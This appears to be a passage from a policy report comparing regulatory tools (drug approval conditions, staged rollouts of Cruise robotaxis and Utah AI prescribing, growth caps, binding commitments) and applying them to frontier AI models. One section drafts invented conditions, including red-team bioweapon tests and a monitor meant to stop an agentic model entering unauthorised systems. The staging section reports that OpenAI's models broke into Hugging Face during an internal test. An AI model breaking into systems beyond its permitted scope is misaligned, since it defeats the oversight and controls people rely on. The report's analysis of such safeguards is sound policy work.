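### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of every year. The new procedure did not apply to withdrawals already in progress, including Makena's.

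Companies have contested only three withdrawals, so there is little evidence on how long they take. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that under the new law, the cancer drug Pepaxto left the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. Under the old law, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2011. The reform probably does more to prevent long delays like Makena's than to speed up ordinary cases.

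The requirement to start trials earlier may matter more. Of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten already had confirmatory studies in progress or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. Congress had in effect made part of a post-approval duty a condition of approval. The company still finishes the trial afterwards, but it has to recruit patients while they cannot get the drug elsewhere.

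This is harder for small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a heart and muscle disease with fewer than 150 known American patients, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial with money the approval would bring in. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

### Whether earlier conditions are more reliable

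The reactor and medicine cases suggest that companies meet conditions more reliably when they receive the benefit only after meeting them. EDF and AREVA closed every issue within a year, while more than half of the American trials in the 2021 count were late.

That comparison is unfair to the drug companies, which had to recruit patients and wait to see whether they lived longer, while the EPR's designers mostly had to produce calculations and drawings. It is better to compare drugs with one another, and *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* cites an analysis in which approvals reached an outcome sooner if the confirmatory trial had started before approval. This supports the lesson on timing, though companies with the most promising drugs may also be the quickest to start trials.

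The case for hold points is stronger when a company fails to meet its conditions. Nobody in Britain had to live near an AP1000 reactor with unresolved safety issues while the design had no customer. Sarepta, by contrast, missed the deadline for confirming that its muscular dystrophy drug Exondys 51 works, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it still sells the drug ten years after approval. Most companies eventually meet conditions that fall due after release, but when one does not, patients bear the risk until the regulator acts.

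Not every condition should be a hold point, because delay also causes deaths. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 American patients by 2022. A sensible rule is to require the company to do everything it can without real customers before release, and to leave for afterwards only the questions that can't be answered without real use.

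For those later questions, a missed deadline is evidence about the product, and a regulator that treats it as only an administrative lapse ignores that evidence. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that among cancer drugs that eventually won full approval, those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start tended to take longer. A regulator would do better to let the permission expire on the due date unless the company has delivered what was required, so that inaction no longer favours the company. Europe comes closer to this than the United States because its conditional authorisations need regular renewal. The myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its authorisation there in December 2023 after the regulator recommended against renewing it.

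### Three conditions for a frontier model

A regulator could apply the same methods to an AI model. Suppose a provider's safety case contains three unproved claims: that its safeguards stop customers from getting help with biological weapons, that the model will not break into computers while working for a customer, and that it rarely helps criminals attack computer systems. The conditions and numbers below are invented.

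> Before public release, a team that the regulator chooses will spend 400 hours asking the model for help with 50 secret tasks involved in making a biological weapon, with the same access as an ordinary customer. The provider may release the model if two independent biologists judge that the team got a usable answer to no more than one task. After a failure, the provider may improve its safeguards and request a retest with new tasks.

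This is a hold point. It needs no deadline because the provider loses sales every day until it passes. The provider can choose its own remedy, as EDF and AREVA did, and may find one quickly. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to its Fable 5 model in 2026. The tasks have to change after each failure, or the provider could block those 50 and still allow similar ones.

> Whenever the model can run commands on a customer's computer, a separate monitor must stop it from entering any system that the customer has not listed. Each month the regulator will stage 200 attempts to enter unlisted systems, and the monitor must stop at least 198. If it stops fewer, the provider must turn off the model's ability to run commands within 24 hours and keep it off until the monitor passes.

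An operating limit like this works only if the regulator can check compliance, so the condition includes a monthly test. The penalty for failure removes only one of the model's functions, which makes it easier to enforce than a ban.

> Before release, the provider must begin a study of 100,000 randomly selected requests about computer security. The provider's permission to answer such requests expires 180 days after release unless the study shows that the model supplied working attack code to unauthorised people fewer than 20 times. If the provider delivers the study by day 120, the permission continues until the regulator has reviewed the study.

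The provider cannot delay starting the study, and it automatically loses the permission if it never finishes. The last sentence protects the provider from a slow regulator.

This condition also has the most obvious drafting problem, the word "unauthorised". A bank employee testing the bank's defences and a thief planning to rob it may type the same request. The regulator could require the provider to verify customers' identities, but that would be a different and more intrusive condition. The threshold is less strict than it looks. Twenty cases in 100,000 is one in 5,000, so a model that received five million such requests a day could supply attack code to the wrong person almost 1,000 times a day and still pass.

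General-purpose use also makes the other two conditions harder to apply. The FDA approved Makena for a particular group of pregnant women, and the British regulators assessed the EPR for a defined range of sites. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. If the regulator names 50 dangerous tasks, it learns little about the ones it did not think of. If it instead requires that the model not "assist serious harm", the provider cannot tell what to build, and nobody can tell when the work is finished.

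The model may also change after it passes. The nuclear regulators dealt with this by freezing the EPR's design as it stood in December 2008 and requiring their agreement to every later change. AI companies update their models far more often, and customers connect them to tools the provider has never seen. If a regulator had to approve every change, it would soon have a backlog, but without reviewing any changes it might be relying on tests of a model no longer in service. The regulator would have to specify which changes require a new test, such as further training or a new ability to act without supervision.

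If users can download the model's weights, the operating limit and the later study lose most of their effect, so the regulator would have to get nearly all the evidence it needed before release. But where the law allows release by default, the regulator can't delay release by withholding consent while it waits for that evidence.

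## Restricted and staged availability

A regulator that cannot list every dangerous use of a general-purpose model in advance can still limit the model's availability while learning how people use it. With staged availability, the regulator relaxes that limit as evidence accumulates.

Regulators can limit a product in at least five ways, but each leaves some harms unaddressed. The examples below come from Cruise, a driverless taxi company in San Francisco, and Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah.

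| Limit | Example | Harm that the limit handles poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only adults can use Nolla's AI | Misuse by someone who lies about their age or borrows an account |
| Places | Cruise could run its taxis only where its permits allowed | Harm that crosses borders, such as an attack on computers |
| Tasks | Nolla's AI can choose only from approved skin treatments | Mistakes within the permitted task |
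| Volume | Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day | A disaster that needs only one car or one request |
| Autonomy | A physician approves each of Nolla's first prescriptions | Errors that a tired or trusting supervisor misses |

### What a stage can teach

Suppose that one request in a million to a new AI model leads to serious harm. The company first gives access to 1,000 customers, who each make 20 requests a day. In 30 days they make 600,000 requests, and there is a 45 percent chance that at least one causes harm. If 100 million people had used the model at the same rate from the start, it would have caused about 2,000 harms a day. The small release keeps the damage low and has a fair chance of revealing the problem.

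But if the rate is one in a billion, the 30-day stage has only a 0.06 percent chance of producing a case, while full release would produce about two a day. The regulator therefore learns almost nothing about a danger this rare from a first month without a case, even though the danger may be intolerable at full scale.

Limiting the number of customers also does little to prevent a harm that needs only one user, or none. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a limit on customers would not have prevented. For such dangers, the regulator would do better to limit what the model can do unsupervised, and to rely on deliberate attempts to make it fail rather than wait for an accident.

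The regulator should ask for evidence that matches the limit it is about to loosen. Before it admits more of the same kind of customer, it needs evidence of a low failure rate among existing ones. Before it admits the general public, it needs tests by people who try to misuse the model, because a few hundred vetted customers probably won't. Before it removes human supervision, it needs to know how often supervisors had to correct the system and how serious the errors were. Each stage must also last long enough for harm to appear, and a user count can't ensure that, because a popular app could sign up its first 100 users in an afternoon.

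A rule of thumb from statistics can help a regulator decide how large each stage should be. After *n* cases without a failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,000 cases go well, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, so a second stage of 10,000 cases could produce up to 30 failures. If 30 failures would be unacceptable, the second stage is too big.

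### Cruise in California

California licenses driverless cars in steps. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which opens the service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company can run a taxi service. Rules approved in April 2026 require a manufacturer to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

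Those distances can reveal common faults but provide very little evidence about the risk of death. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. A car with ten times that death rate would still have a better than 99 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through the stages in order. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to operate throughout the city at all hours. Just over a week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and its passenger was hurt.

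The DMV responded with a mild measure, asking Cruise to halve its fleet immediately. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the department finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action. *San Francisco orders Cruise cut robotaxi fleet after collision firetruck* (Hull, 2023) describes the measure as an order, but the department's statement, which Mission Local published in full, calls it a request. In that statement, the department also reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so Cruise had little to gain by declining.

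On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

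The second reason was that, according to the department, Cruise had first shown it video of the crash that ended before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

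Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension sent it back to the first stage. The department set no end date but told the company what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year after that, the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its Californian driverless permits.

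The DMV went from a voluntary fleet cut to a suspension in about ten weeks. Halving the fleet reduced the chance of an accident like the one in October, but it did not fix the fault that made a car pull over with a person underneath. The dragging alone might have justified suspension, but the missing information made it much easier to defend, because each step in a staged system depends on what the company reports about the last one.

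California has since strengthened the DMV's power to restrict a fleet without suspending it. In 2023 the department relied on Cruise agreeing to shrink its fleet. According to CDLLife, the 2026 rules let the department impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather when public safety requires them. It can now order a reduction even if the company objects. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the rules also require more rigorous safety cases from manufacturers.

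### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah applies the same approach to AI in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using this arrangement to let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The service has three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

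In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot ends on 5 October 2027, and Nolla says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations.

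The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter requirements. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the cases it must block or pass to a human. Later reviews are less frequent than in the press accounts, with a monthly audit of at least 10 percent of prescriptions in the last stage.

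The table shows the probability that reviewers would see at least one harmful prescription, assuming each patient gets one prescription and reviewers recognise every harmful one.

| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If none of the first 100 prescriptions is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and 12 of the next 400 patients could receive a harmful one. If none of the first 500 is harmful, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent, or one patient in 170, which would still be poor evidence of safety for a drug that can kill.

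Staged release is more reasonable for acne cream. Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These exclusions address the rare, serious harms that 500 cases would probably miss, so the stages are left to catch more ordinary mistakes, which they do fairly well. For example, if physicians would disagree with the AI in one case out of ten, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement on 100 cases.

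An agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, which is why the separate rule on hard stops matters. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may be inclined to accept it, which would raise the rate. Physicians often disagree with one another, so a system can fall short of the target without being wrong.

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, shows some of these problems. Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions that a physician has already written. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had accepted the renewal in 97 percent of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state began an independent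 review. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still checking every renewal.

The state also tightened the conditions for Doctronic's pilot to advance. The pilot was originally due to move on after 250 prescriptions in total. Doctronic's list had 191 drugs, so that would have averaged about 1.3 prescriptions per drug, and common drugs could have accounted for most of the 250. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. A third company, Legion Health, must reach more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would pass the first test about one time in eight.

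Careful staging can also make it easier for officials to turn down calls for stronger action. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot, which the board had learned of only after it went live. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason at the time, but it will no longer apply once the AI starts sending prescriptions to pharmacies by itself.

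By then, the state will depend on its unusually strong power to reverse course. It can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, or let it expire, and the company has no property right to take part. In the prescribing pilots for new treatments, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. These terms make a severe response legally easier, though patients who have come to rely on the service may still complain.

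Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that also needed permission from the FDA. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves Nolla responsible for getting any federal approval it needs, so following the state's stages does not protect the company if the FDA decides that the system needed its permission.

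### Growth caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing

Some companies are already too large for a regulator to start them off with 100 customers, and closing them would hurt the public, but the regulator can still stop them from growing. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did this to Wells Fargo in February 2018, after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, and fines had not solved the bank's problems. It ordered the bank to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion.

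To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk control, get the Federal Reserve's approval for them, carry them out, and pass an outside review. The bank at first expected this to be quick. The cap lasted more than seven years, until June 2025, with an exception in 2020 for emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

The cap did limit Wells Fargo's size. The bank's assets in early 2025 were still about $1.95 trillion, while those of JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion. It is harder to tell how much the cap improved the bank's conduct, because Wells Fargo also changed its chief executive twice and faced orders from other regulators. The cap also did not protect existing customers. In December 2022 another agency ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion in compensation and penalties for mishandling loans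 and accounts, partly while the cap was in force.

The Federal Reserve could wait because the cap left existing accounts open, and other banks could lend to anyone Wells Fargo turned away. Each year of delay meant more lost growth for the bank but very little harm to the regulator. In the simple model of credibility, *C* stayed low, so Wells Fargo had no reason to expect the Federal Reserve to give in.

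The FAA placed a similar cap on Boeing. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft. When it cleared them to fly again later that month, it also capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. It later asked Boeing for an improvement plan and tracked six measures, including workers' proficiency and the hours spent redoing faulty work. In October 2025 it raised the cap to 42 a month.

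The evidence that this cap changed anything is weaker. Boeing's production fell far below 38 a month in 2024, partly because the company slowed its assembly line to fix defects and partly because of a strike. Production did not return to 38 until the spring of 2025, so the limit held it back for about five months. The prospect of a higher limit probably gave Boeing a reason to improve its scores on the six measures, but the company needed to fix its factories anyway.

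The Wells Fargo cap limited the bank's total size, while Boeing's limited how fast the company could add aircraft, so the number of 737 MAXs in service kept growing by up to 456 a year. A limit on speed gives inspectors time to keep up, but a hidden fault still spreads. For an AI model already in wide use, a ceiling on daily requests would resemble the Wells Fargo cap and a monthly limit on new customers would resemble Boeing's, but neither would make the model safer for its existing users.

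### Who gets access first

The main objection to limited access is that it favours the customers the company or the regulator chooses. A bank with early access to a powerful new model could find weaknesses in its own software, or write better software, months before its competitors. Large companies are likely to get access first because they are easier to vet and have staff to handle the paperwork. A government could also reward its friends through any gated release that officials influence, including that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026.

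Limits on producers have a similar effect. Waymo could keep running taxis in San Francisco while Cruise was suspended, and each of Utah's agreements gives rights only to one named company. Utah replies that any company can apply and that it publishes the agreements, including their benchmarks. A competitor can therefore see what it must do to get the same terms, though it still has to spend months in review.

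Early access is also a burden, because the company discovers its mistakes on its first customers. Some of those at risk never chose to take part, such as the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged. A regulator that starts in one city or state should be able to explain why its residents ought to bear the risk, and make sure that someone will compensate them for any harm. Utah's agreements forbid companies to disclaim liability for medical harm and require them to have insurance or enough money of their own to pay claims.

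A regulator can reduce favouritism by restricting what a system may do instead of who may use it, where that is enough. Anyone in Utah who meets the medical criteria can use Nolla's app, because the main restriction is on what it prescribes. Where places are scarce, the regulator can publish the criteria and pick at random among the applicants who meet them. Random selection would also produce better evidence, since a random group resembles later customers more closely than the company's favourites do.

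Random selection would make less sense for a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, because the purpose of limiting its release is to let some organisations repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Many people depend on organisations that run hospitals, power grids or widely used software, so these have a stronger claim to early access than an ordinary business. The advantage should still be temporary, with a published date or test for wider access. Otherwise the chosen customers will have an incentive to argue at every review that the model is not yet safe enough for anyone else.

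## Binding commitments negotiated in place of a prohibition

A regulator can also let the company propose limits on its own product. If the regulator accepts them as a *commitment*, they become legally binding and the case closes, usually without a finding that the company broke the law. Companies sometimes make promises outside such a procedure, as Anthropic did to the US government in June 2026, but a formal commitment gives the regulator a decision it can enforce.

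The AI Act's version closely resembles Article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which applies to EU competition law. The European Commission investigates and tells the company its concerns in a preliminary assessment. At this point the Commission must intend to order the company to stop, so Article 9 is not meant for cases the Commission would otherwise drop. The company then offers commitments. The Commission publishes a summary of the case and the offer, gives outsiders at least a month to comment, and consults a committee of national competition authorities. If satisfied, it adopts a decision that makes the commitments binding on the company, for a fixed period if it wishes, and declares that it has no further grounds for action.

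If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. It can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies. The Commission has to prove only that the company broke the promise, not that the original conduct was illegal.

A company's offer depends on how much it expects to lose by fighting a prohibition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prohibition would cost the company €400 million, a legal fight would cost €20 million, and the company estimates a 50 percent chance that the regulator will impose a prohibition and successfully defend it in court. Fighting would cost an expected €220 million, so the company should be willing to offer a safeguard that costs €100 million. If it estimates the chance at 10 percent, the expected cost of fighting falls to €60 million, and the company will offer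 something cheaper or nothing. A regulator that negotiates commitments therefore needs a credible threat of prohibition, though prohibition need not be certain.

### Article 93(3) of the AI Act

| | Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 | Article 93(3) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can offer | Any company facing an order to stop | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| When | After a preliminary assessment | During a structured dialogue |
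| What the offer must address | The Commission's competition concerns | A systemic risk at Union level |
| Comments from outsiders | At least one month | Not mentioned |
| Reopening the case | If facts change materially, the company breaks its promise, or its information was misleading | Not mentioned |

Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act is narrow in scope. A provider accused of breaking the Act's copyright rules could not use it to settle the case through binding commitments, and neither could the provider of a less capable model.

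The lack of a reopening clause matters more for AI than it did for older products, because a provider may retrain its model within months. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 adds grounds for reopening similar to those in Article 9. But a provider could object, as it could to interim measures, that a procedural regulation cannot add a power to the Act. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, avoids this objection by including the reopening clause in its own article on commitments. Better Regulation's *Article 25 Commitments* reproduces that article.

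The penalty is also less clear than in competition law. Article 101 of the AI Act does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would probably argue that disobeying a binding decision fits one of the listed grounds. If a court disagreed, the Commission would have to reopen the case or prove the underlying breach, work the commitment was supposed to save.

The Commission could avoid some of these problems by accepting only offers that deal with them. A provider that wants its case closed could agree to an expiry date, regular tests, and a new review whenever it retrains the model.

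### Microsoft's browser screen and TikTok's rewards

In 2009 the European Commission was investigating Microsoft for bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. Microsoft committed to show European users a screen from which they could choose a different browser, and to keep showing it until 2014. The Commission's *Commission fines Microsoft for non-compliance with browser choice commitments* (2013) reports that users had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen by November 2010. From May 2011 Microsoft did not include the screen with Windows 7 Service Pack 1, an update to the operating system. About 15 million users were not shown the screen before the failure came to light in July 2012.

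The Commission sent Microsoft formal objections that October and fined it €561 million in March 2013. The case took only eight months because the Commission had to show only that the screen was missing, which Microsoft admitted, and not that the bundling was illegal. The law firm William Fry put the maximum fine at more than €5 billion, and the Commission treated Microsoft's cooperation as a mitigating factor.

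This was the first fine for breaking a commitment, although the Commission had by then accepted commitments in 29 competition cases. That may be because companies usually keep their commitments, or because the Commission seldom checks. The browser screen was about as easy to monitor as a commitment can be, since millions of people were supposed to see it and rival browser makers had a strong interest in making sure it appeared. Outsiders would probably take longer to notice if an AI company weakened a filter inside its model.

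TikTok gave up a whole feature in 2024, which is easier to check. In April it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Digital Services Act required TikTok to assess the risks before launch, but it had not submitted an assessment. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it two days later.

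On 5 August the Commission bound TikTok to its commitments to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got around the withdrawal. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the case took 105 days, and any breach of the commitments would automatically breach the Digital Services Act. The Commission would therefore not have to prove that the rewards were addictive.

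The case closed quickly largely because of the threat of suspension and because TikTok had little to lose. The programme was only weeks old and had reached two countries. The Commission was still investigating a broader case against TikTok, opened in February, when this one closed. An AI company might give up a new feature just as readily, but it would fight much harder over its main model.

### Grok and the Irish regulator

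In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. X gave the court an undertaking to suspend its use of the data it had collected from EU users' posts between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the undertaking permanent, and the case ended.

That promise left open whether X could lawfully train on posts outside the batch it covered. The DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts for training in April 2025. In November 2026 it objected to a new source of data. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* relays a POLITICO report that X had trained models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice after the DPC asked. The 2024 undertaking did not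 prevent this practice because it covered only public posts from a period of less than three months.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) then obtained broader promises from several companies. An AI agent that manages someone's email can read messages from people who never agreed to its use and may not know about it. Some companies had planned to train their models on such messages. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, announces "clear commitments" that the companies will not train on private communications.

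The negotiations took weeks, and the companies made their promises before the training began. But the DPC did not name the companies, so their users cannot tell who promised what. Its statement mentions no formal decision that makes the promises binding. If a company broke one, the DPC would probably have to prove a breach of EU privacy law from the beginning. The DPC did state its view that training on private communications is illegal. Other companies can learn more from that than from its settlement with LinkedIn, where it neither approved the training nor objected further.

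### Facebook's consent orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, negotiates *consent orders*. The agency drafts a complaint, and the company agrees to an order that settles it, often while denying wrongdoing. After a public comment period, the commissioners vote on the final order. A company that breaks the final order faces financial penalties.

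The FTC finalized an order against Facebook in August 2012, after charging that the company had promised users privacy and then repeatedly shared their information. Facebook had to obtain users' express consent before sharing beyond their settings, run a privacy programme, and pay for an independent audit every two years. One commissioner dissented, partly because Facebook expressly denied liability. eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved* reported a maximum penalty of $16,000 per violation.

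According to the FTC's (2019) complaint, Facebook began breaking the order within four months. It removed a notice telling users that their friends' apps could collect their information, while it was still sharing that information. The FTC alleged that some of this sharing continued until at least June 2018, despite the audits.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a settlement with the FTC, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year. At the maximum penalty of $16,000 per violation, that equals 312,500 violations. More than 185 million people in the United States and Canada used Facebook every day, so the FTC could perhaps have sought far more, though it would have had to prove its case in court.

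The new order, which lasts 20 years, corrects some weaknesses of the old one. Outside assessors must gather their own evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers tell them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must personally certify every quarter that the company is complying, and can face criminal penalties for a false certification. The commissioners approved the settlement 3 to 2. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it left the company's financial incentives in place.

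By 2023 the FTC believed that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken this order too. The Record describes allegations that Meta misled parents about whom their children could contact in its Messenger Kids app. Yuan and Swift (2026), in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*, report that the FTC tried to reopen the order and add new restrictions, which could include a ban on using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI.

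Meta disputes that the FTC can change the settlement by itself. Its lawyer told the agency at a 2024 hearing that Facebook had clearly agreed to later changes to the 2012 order but not to the order that replaced it. The government responds that Meta negotiated knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 Meta was still arguing before a federal judge that only the court could oversee the settlement.

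### Rytr, and how easily a bargain ends

The FTC found it much easier to cancel an order than to tighten one. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged that this feature helped people deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and the order of 16 December that year banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following year.

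On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the whole order. According to Inside Privacy, this was its first action under the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the agency to review old orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner by then, conclude that the original complaint never described an offence, much as Ferguson had argued in dissent. They do not rely on any change in Rytr's behaviour.

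They may be right about the law. The complaint identified no false review that a Rytr customer had published, and a tool that drafts reviews has honest uses. But because Rytr had settled, no court had ruled on either view. The FTC can reopen an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it, and says it needs no stronger reason to do so than it needed for the original decision. Rytr consented, so the agency did not have to wait the usual 30 days for a reply.

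An American consent order lasts only as long as the agency wants to keep it, and the agency's leadership can change with an election. That risk grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' independence from the president, a ruling that Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* describes.

In May 2026 X asked the FTC to end a 2022 privacy order about 16 years early. X, then called Twitter, had accepted the order and a $150 million penalty after using phone numbers that people gave for account security to target advertisements. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports X's argument that lifting the order is critical to American leadership in AI. X also argued that the company that accepted the order no longer existed. Budington (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *X’s FTC Petition to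 Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a change of name should not release a company from its duties.

In the EU, Article 9 lets the Commission reopen a case only if the facts change, the company breaks a promise or the information provided was misleading, so a new commissioner who merely dislikes a bargain has less room to undo it. But the Commission can still stop checking whether the company complies, without having to announce it.

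### How often negotiated terms work in mergers

Competition authorities approve many mergers on terms that the companies offer, and they have later reviewed how those terms worked. A *structural* remedy changes who owns something, usually by having a business sold to a competitor. A *behavioural* remedy governs what the merged company does afterwards, for example by requiring it to supply its rivals on fair terms.

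In *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), the FTC examined 50 of its orders in detail and judged that more than 80 percent had preserved or restored competition. Every sale of a complete, working business succeeded, compared with about 70 percent of sales of selected assets. The few orders that relied on rules of conduct also succeeded, but all concerned mergers between companies at different stages of production, which usually pose less danger to competition. A 2005 European Commission study of remedies from 1996 to 2000, most of them structural, rated 57 percent as effective, 24 percent as partly effective and 7 percent as ineffective, with the rest unclear.

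Both agencies were assessing their own work. The economist John Kwoka measured price changes instead in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), and found larger price increases after mergers with behavioural remedies than after those with divestitures. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, criticised his small sample and methods, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

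Any difference probably arises because a company sells a business once but has to keep a promise about its conduct every day, often against its own interest. Most commitments about an AI model would be behavioural, such as keeping a safeguard switched on or limiting what the model does for unverified customers. The nearest equivalent to a sale would be a one-off step that is hard to reverse, such as permanently removing a function or deleting a set of training data. TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards programme was closer to this type, and Facebook's privacy programme was a typical behavioural remedy.

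### Whether the bargain is worth it

Commitments are most useful where formal enforcement is slow. By September 2026 the DPC had fined companies about €4.5 billion, of which they had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company owes it. A negotiated safeguard that takes effect within months may protect people better than a much harsher decision that spends years in court.

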